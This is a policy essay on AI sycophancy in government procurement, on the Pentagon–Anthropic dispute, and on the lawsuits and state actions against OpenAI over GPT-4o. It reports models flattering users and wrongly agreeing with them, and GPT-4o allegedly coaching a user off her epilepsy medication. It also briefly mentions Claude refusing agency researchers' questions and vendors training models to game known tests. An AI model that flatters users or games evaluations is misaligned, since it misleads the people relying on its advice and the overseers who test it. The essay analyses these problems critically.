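Under Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, agency heads may buy only language models built according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas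 such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must put both principles into new contracts and should add them to existing ones where practicable. They must request some information from every vendor and may request more if the planned use calls for it.

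| Information or tool | Must agencies request it? | Value for detecting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | None, since it covers permitted uses |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | Useful if the vendor reports a sycophancy score |
| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Yes | Likely to collect unwelcome answers more than pleasing ones |
| System prompts | No | Would reveal an instruction to agree with users |
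| Bias tests, such as pairs of political prompts | No | Depends on how the evaluator scores the pairs |
| Scores for helpfulness, honesty or accuracy | No | Honesty and accuracy scores could help, but helpfulness scores may reward agreement |

Neither the order nor the memo mentions flattery or sycophancy, but the truth-seeking principle rules out much of it. If an analyst asks whether a training scheme raised employment and adds that the minister is sure it did, a model that agrees despite contrary evidence is not being truthful about a factual question. The principle applies less clearly to excessive praise for the minister's speech, because an opinion about a speech is barely "factual information or analysis".

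The neutrality principle does less to prevent sycophancy and may even permit it. It bars developers from encoding judgments on purpose, but a tendency to agree usually comes from training that nobody designed to produce it. The order also exempts judgments that the user prompts. If an official who identifies as a committed supporter asks whether a tariff has worked, and the model answers as a supporter would, the vendor could argue that the official prompted that judgment.

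A test for political bias can miss sycophancy. In a hypothetical test, an evaluator asks each model about 100 policies twice, once as a supporter of the policy and once as an opponent. A model with a fixed slant endorses 80 of the policies whoever is asking. A sycophantic model endorses 90 when a supporter asks and 10 when an opponent does. Its average is 50, so an evaluator who scores only the average would find it perfectly balanced. To detect the sycophancy, the evaluator has to compare the two sets of answers, which differ by 80 endorsements. An agency that already asks vendors for tests with paired prompts could therefore measure sycophancy at little extra cost.

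OMB's requirements do not apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. The truth-seeking rule is therefore optional for some of the highest-stakes advice. The Pentagon does run its own tests before it deploys a new Claude model. The department and its cloud suppliers give the model prompts that mimic real tasks, then compare its answers with model baselines and with people's answers. These tests could also use paired prompts that differ only in the commander's stated expectation of an attack.

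### Whether the rules reward accuracy

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as a way to protect Americans from answers that put ideology ahead of accuracy. The order's main example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. Any buyer could reasonably object to that factual error.

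The rules also limit what an agency can do to a vendor. The order tells OMB to give vendors latitude in how they comply, and lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt or specifications. An agency that ends a contract for noncompliance can charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model, but only after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. When OMB restated the neutrality principle, it left out the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order, so OMB's version applies equally to dogmas of the left and the right.

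The objection is that the order's terms are vague enough for officials to punish accurate answers they dislike. The order does not define "ideological dogmas", and its opening section counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. Suppose an official asks why women in an agency win fewer promotions, and the model summarises research on unconscious bias, including its weaknesses. The truth-seeking principle seems to require such an answer, but an official who dislikes the answer could say the model has incorporated a forbidden concept. Trump's remarks do little to clarify where the line falls. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

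A vendor also risks more when its model gives an unwelcome answer than when it gives a pleasing one. OMB advises agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a vendor that lost a contract over an accurate answer would have to rely on the contract itself, statutes or the Constitution. The easiest way to avoid that risk is to make the model cautious on the subjects officials care about most.

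The reporting system could add to this pressure, since people rarely complain about answers they like. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to officials who have stated a view. It correctly contradicts the official in 300 answers, wrongly contradicts in 50, wrongly agrees in 50 and correctly agrees in 600. If officials report 5% of the correct contradictions, 20% of the wrong contradictions, 2% of the wrong agreements and none of the correct agreements, the vendor receives 26 reports. Of these, 25 are about answers that contradicted the official, and 15 of those answers were correct. A vendor that treated every report as an error would train the model to contradict officials less. An agency could prevent this by having a specialist check each report before sending it to the vendor.

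Hickok (2026), writing in the national security law publication Lawfare, objects that OMB's memo lets vendors evaluate their own models and puts existing contracts under little scrutiny. Her criticism that the memo is too lax is compatible with the criticism that its terms are too vague. As with Gujarat's old penalties for auditors, rules without checks give vendors little reason to improve accuracy in general, but officials can still invoke those rules over a particular answer that annoys them. The argument about vagueness concerns what the terms permit, and is not evidence that any agency has punished a vendor for an accurate answer.

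### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's best-documented conflict with an AI vendor was over terms of use. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

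Hegseth argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions.

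At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that many other vendors had "never raised" them. He gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from contracts, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

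Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military business. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the reasons in a four-page memo, objecting to the terms Anthropic had insisted on and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

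Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She also found that the designation before her had no basis in the law Hegseth used, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She granted a permanent injunction against that designation and several agencies' bans, but noted that the department remained free to choose its vendors.

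On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation, made under FASCSA, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may interfere with a system. The majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

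The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin had also considered the incident and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing in the record showed the agency was dissatisfied.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit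 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is limited evidence for a forecast.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, while Lin's injunction still protects the company from the wider ban. Mondaq advises contractors that they need to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins.

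### What other vendors may learn from it

The dispute does not show that the Pentagon prefers flattery. Hegseth praised Claude in the same meeting where he threatened Anthropic. Anthropic also told the California court that, outside the negotiations, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The failures that the appeals judges cited were refusals to help, which are different from telling a general that his plan will fail, as an adviser should.

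The dispute is relevant instead to whether vendors will risk refusing the department anything. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. If the government's measures took effect, the company expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, at least ten times as much, because the measures also affected its other customers. The government submitted no evidence against that estimate. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so a vendor that refuses must also expect a rival to replace it. Even so, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

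How far the lesson extends to a model's answers depends partly on why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term prompted the designation and that its public advocacy played no part. If so, a vendor that accepts the Pentagon's terms has no reason to fear being punished for its model's frank answers. The California court found that the government was retaliating against criticism. If that is right, a vendor might reasonably wonder whether officials who punished a company for public criticism would tolerate a model that disagreed with them. That would still be an inference, since neither case was about a model's advice.

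The appeals ruling adds a second, more direct pressure by allowing the Pentagon to treat how a vendor trains its model as a security risk. A vendor can reduce that risk by training the model to refuse fewer requests. This won't necessarily make the model agree with mistaken officials, because a model can carry out a request without endorsing the belief behind it. But rewarding compliance broadly could also encourage agreement, so a vendor that makes this change should measure sycophancy before and after.

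The government's later conduct suggests that a very capable model gives its maker some protection. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cyber defence. Government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin replied that the rise reflected her earlier injunction, which had kept the measures from taking effect. A vendor with a weaker product, or without the money for two lawsuits, would have been much worse off.

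### A purchase decided by staff ratings

Most government purchases of AI involve no public dispute, and an agency is more likely to end up with a sycophantic model through an ordinary trial. Suppose a benefits agency tests two models, A and B. Each of 200 caseworkers gives each model ten cases, states their own initial view of every case, and rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The caseworkers' initial view is right 80% of the time, and when it is right, both models agree with it. When it is wrong, A points out the mistake 70% of the time and B does so 30% of the time. On average, caseworkers rate answers that agree with them 4.4 and answers that correct them 3.4.

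| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness rating | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Mistakes left uncorrected per 10,000 cases | 600 | 1,400 |

The official in charge picks B because staff rated it higher. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point, 2,000 ratings per model are enough to make the 0.08 difference statistically significant. A larger trial would make the official more confident in B, even though it is the worse model.

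The agency may not notice its mistake afterwards. Suppose three quarters of B's 800 extra errors wrongly deny someone a benefit, and one in five of those claimants appeals. The agency then has to deal with 120 more appeals, but it keeps the money it owed to the other 480 people, so B could look like good value in its accounts.

The assumption that a correction lowers a model's rating by a full point may be too pessimistic. Caseworkers might slightly prefer the less sycophantic model, as participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did, especially if its warnings save them from errors. But if they rated corrections and agreement equally, A and B would tie, and the official would still learn nothing about the 800 errors from the ratings.

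OMB's rules allow the official to ask both vendors for honesty and accuracy scores, although these may come from the vendors' own tests. The agency could get better evidence from its own files. It could take 100 old cases in which a tribunal overturned the caseworker, remove the tribunal's decision, and give each model the file with the caseworker's original view. At the rates in this example, A would catch about 70 of the mistakes and B about 30. The agency should add 100 cases in which the tribunal upheld the caseworker, since a model that objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It could then set a minimum score on both sets and use staff ratings only to choose among the models that pass.

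## Whether courts, regulators and outside tests change the incentive

In most of the examples so far, the vendor keeps the revenue from a flattering model while others bear the losses. Lawsuits could change that by making the vendor pay. Suppose flattery earns a vendor an extra $100 million a year but contributes to 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also leads 100,000 other users into poor decisions that cost them $2,000 each, or $200 million in total. If 25 of the injured users or bereaved families win $8 million each, the vendor pays $200 million in damages and would have done better without the flattery.

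The vendor may have a cheaper option, though. If it can prevent all 50 injuries by spending $10 million on training the model to handle crises safely, it keeps the other $90 million. Users still lose $200 million through poor decisions, and the vendor pays none of that unless somebody sues over them.

### The families' suits over GPT-4o

The best-known suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents, argues that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger. It lists "heightened sycophancy" among five features that OpenAI allegedly built into GPT-4o to make users dependent on it, along with memory, a human-like manner, a habit of prolonging conversations and constant availability. It also alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations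 about self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025.

Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so his parents can't blame that release. Their case is about the ordinary GPT-4o, so a ruling in their favour would matter more to vendors than one about a faulty update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company answered that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" or other improper use of ChatGPT. Chat logs can show what the model wrote to him, but a court would still have to decide whether the design was defective and whether it caused his death.

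In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raine case with 11 others, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The Wall Street Journal counted 13 suits, possibly because it included one that the plaintiffs had listed but Murphy left out for lack of proper notice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight suits in the original request were wrongful-death claims. Living users brought the other three. Murphy's order was procedural and did not address whether any of the claims were true. It paused all 12 cases until the courts assigned a trial judge.

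One of the 12 involves a victim who was not the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and directed them at her before he killed her and himself (Fortune (2025)). The son's estate is suing separately in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge let that suit continue alongside the state one, partly because the cause of her death is a different question from the cause of his (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

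A newer suit may have stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after GPT-4o allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication and praised her for refusing a blood test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents' lawyers also cite the Model Spec, which makes copyright a firmer limit than medical advice. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model. But in April 2025, users had already published GPT-4o's praise for stopping medication. Mint reports that in October 2025 Altman said the model was harming some users, while promising to keep it available to paying adults.

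The courts also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product to which product liability law applies. OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI might also argue that the First Amendment protects the model's answers as speech, or that they are covered by Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. The closest precedent, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned another company's chatbot. A federal court let the main product claims proceed, but the case settled before the court ruled on their merits. National Law Review reads that early decision as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq describes the question as still open.

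The families' suits were still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. No court appears to have ruled that sycophancy is a design defect.

### Action by the states

State attorneys general can act even if no bereaved family sues. Forty-two of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and demanded more safety testing (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena requests records on advertising, user retention, health data, the treatment of minors and "model sycophancy", according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

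A subpoena demands documents and doesn't accuse the company of anything. The likely legal theory is that a model trained to flatter people deceives them or treats them unfairly, which state consumer law forbids. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would cooperate. The attorneys general do not appear to have published any findings, but the subpoena could still matter a great deal because OpenAI's internal records might show how much weight it gave to users' ratings and what staff wrote about sycophancy before the April release. Outsiders have so far had to piece this together from blog posts and interviews.

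Florida had already sued on 1 June. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) names Altman personally as well as five OpenAI entities. Florida alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users to keep them talking, because longer conversations produce more data and more subscriptions (ArcaMax). The allegation is close to the critics' argument about competition, but Florida would still need evidence that OpenAI saw agreement as a way to make money.

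Florida also quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive, according to PPC Land. The admission is fair evidence, but quoting it gives other vendors a reason to explain their mistakes less openly than OpenAI did.

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They used the same outside lawyers, and parts of the complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users and made them dependent. In a press release, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, described "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails" (quoted in RadarOnline, *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit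 From 8 States*, 2026).

The states want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and changes to how ChatGPT works (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. As of December, the states do not appear to have proved any of these claims in court.

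Unlike the families, a state can generally win a penalty for misleading advertising without proving that the product caused a particular death. But a vendor can weaken such a case by promising less. OpenAI, for example, could stop calling ChatGPT safe without making its answers any franker. The threat of a suit could still make vendors more careful about the claims they do publish, such as that a new model is two-thirds less sycophantic.

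States can impose large costs without winning a verdict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims over teenagers' use of its social networks. A similar settlement with OpenAI would probably also focus on children and might do little to reduce flattery of adults, such as excessive praise for their business plans.

### What liability is likely to miss

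The lawsuits may already have influenced OpenAI. Lawyers for the plaintiffs told the Wall Street Journal that their cases had pushed the company to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI publicly attributed the retirement to low use. Fear of lawsuits might also explain why OpenAI's recent system cards report scores for self-harm and emotional reliance but not for general sycophancy, although concern for users in danger would explain this equally well.

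The families also face a problem of proof, because the plaintiff in an American civil case usually has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 10 in every million users would have a certain kind of crisis anyway, and flattery raises the number to 15. The chance that flattery caused any particular crisis is then 33%. On statistics alone, all 15 people would lose, and the vendor would pay nothing for the five crises it caused. If flattery raised the number to 25, the chance would be 60% and all 25 would win, including the 10 who would have had a crisis anyway.

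The families therefore rely on chat logs, which can show that a model discouraged someone from seeking help but can't show what that person would have done after talking to a franker model. The Raines also blame several features, so a jury could find ChatGPT defective without deciding that its flattery was a defect. OpenAI might then change the model's memory or how it handles crises.

Most bad advice never reaches court. National Law Review notes that the coordinated cases "have nothing to do with hallucinated facts or bad business advice". American product liability law generally covers injury and property damage, not purely financial losses. The owner of a failed café would therefore probably have to sue over a broken contract or a false promise, and would also have to show that franker advice would have saved the business.

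A misled government is a harder case. Suppose a minister asks a model whether a hospital reform will cut waiting times, the model agrees that it will, and the reform wastes $50 million. The ministry could try to sue the vendor, but only if the contract had promised something about the quality of the advice, and ministers would have to explain in public why they relied on it. Patients and taxpayers have no contract with the vendor and may never learn that anyone consulted a model. Adams's estate can sue although she was not the user, but her death was visible and there was a chat history to examine. A patient who waits two extra months for an operation has no such visible harm to point to and no chat history.

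### Tests before release and who runs them

An independent test before release could catch flattery that would never lead to a lawsuit. If a poor score delayed a launch or appeared in the announcement, the vendor would have a reason to reduce flattery even where users enjoy it. The attorneys general have demanded something similar for safety in general, and so have the parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide. His parents want a court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)).

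Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, notes that OpenAI had neither disclosed which benchmarks it uses to decide when to release a model nor arranged for outsiders to verify its fixes, although public tests of sycophancy were available. OpenAI has since adopted sycophancy tests, which it runs itself.

Outsiders can test models for sycophancy, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's models in 2025. The main objection is that a vendor can train a model to pass a known test. A model may also flatter only its most susceptible users, as one did in experiments with simulated users. Testers would therefore need to keep their questions secret, change them often and include long conversations with memory switched on. They would also need to say which behaviours they measure.

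Who hires the testers also matters. In Gujarat, auditors became far more accurate once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. A comparable system for AI would collect a fee from every vendor and assign testers at random. No government appears to have set one up for sycophancy. The strongest objection is that testers would then depend on whoever controlled the fund. In the United States, officials can already end contracts over "ideological" answers, and appointing the testers would give them another way to pressure vendors. Giving control to a body that buys no AI would reduce but not remove that risk.

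### Publishing trial results and changing the reward

A vendor could also publish its A/B test measurements, such as how many users came back and how often the new model wrongly agreed with them. Georgetown Law asked how the April update had performed on OpenAI's internal measures and what result the company required for a launch. If OpenAI had known it would have to publish the answers, its managers would have had to defend releasing a model that users liked but expert testers thought was off. OpenAI published a little of this information for GPT-5 but has not kept doing so.

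The usual objection to publishing vendors' return rates and sycophancy results is that they are trade secrets, but a more serious one is that publication could spread the problem. If a vendor announced that a warmer, more agreeable version had raised its return rate by two percentage points, every competitor would learn that flattery brings users back. Vendors might also stop measuring sycophancy to avoid creating evidence for lawsuits. Regulators could partly avoid these problems by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing only the sycophancy results.

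Giving immediate approval less weight in training would address the cause more directly. OpenAI promised to do this after the rollback, and Shapira and colleagues proposed an agreement penalty with a similar aim. The evidence for both is mostly theoretical, and if Yang and colleagues are right about where most sycophancy comes from, much of it might remain even if approval counted for less.

A court or regulator would also find such a rule hard to enforce, because a rating's influence on training depends on its weight multiplied by its score. If a vendor cuts the weight on thumbs-up ratings from 0.4 to 0.2 but doubles the scores those ratings produce, the ratings influence training as much as before. A regulator would do better to limit how often the finished model wrongly agrees with users and let the vendor decide how to meet that limit.

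### Contracts that pay for corrections

Large customers could act without waiting for a regulator by signing purchase contracts that pay the vendor more if its model corrects their mistakes. OMB's rules already let American agencies ask for honesty and accuracy scores, but no agency appears to have tied payment to whether a model corrects the agency's staff. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat is the closest evidence that such payments can work, but it rewarded people directly, whereas a vendor would still have to retrain its model.

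The biggest risk is that the vendor trains the model to contradict people whether or not they are wrong. Suppose staff are right 80% of the time, and a buyer scores two models by the number of mistakes each one corrects minus the number of correct views it disputes.

| | Blunt model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes it corrects | 90% | 70% |
| Correct views it wrongly disputes | 20% | 2% |
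| Score on 100 mistaken and 100 correct views | 70 | 68 |
| Score on 200 mistaken and 800 correct views | 20 | 124 |

The blunt model wins narrowly when mistaken and correct views are equally common, but the careful model wins easily with the proportions found in real work. Out of 1,000 questions, the blunt model objects 340 times and is wrong in 160 of them, while the careful model objects 156 times and is wrong in 16. Staff would soon learn to ignore the blunt model, including the 180 times it was right.

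The contract's test should therefore contain about as many mistakes as the staff make, or weight the results to match. It should also reflect the cost of each kind of error. If a missed mistake costs the buyer ten times as much as a needless objection, the blunt model is the better choice, provided that staff still read its warnings.

Someone also has to decide which views were mistaken. If the buyer leaves this to the people who hold those views, they may count a correct objection as the model's error, and the buyer would then be paying the vendor for agreeing with them. A company could instead compare past forecasts with actual sales, and a benefits agency could use tribunal decisions. A minister's new policy may have no such record, so the contract would have to rely on how the model handled older decisions.
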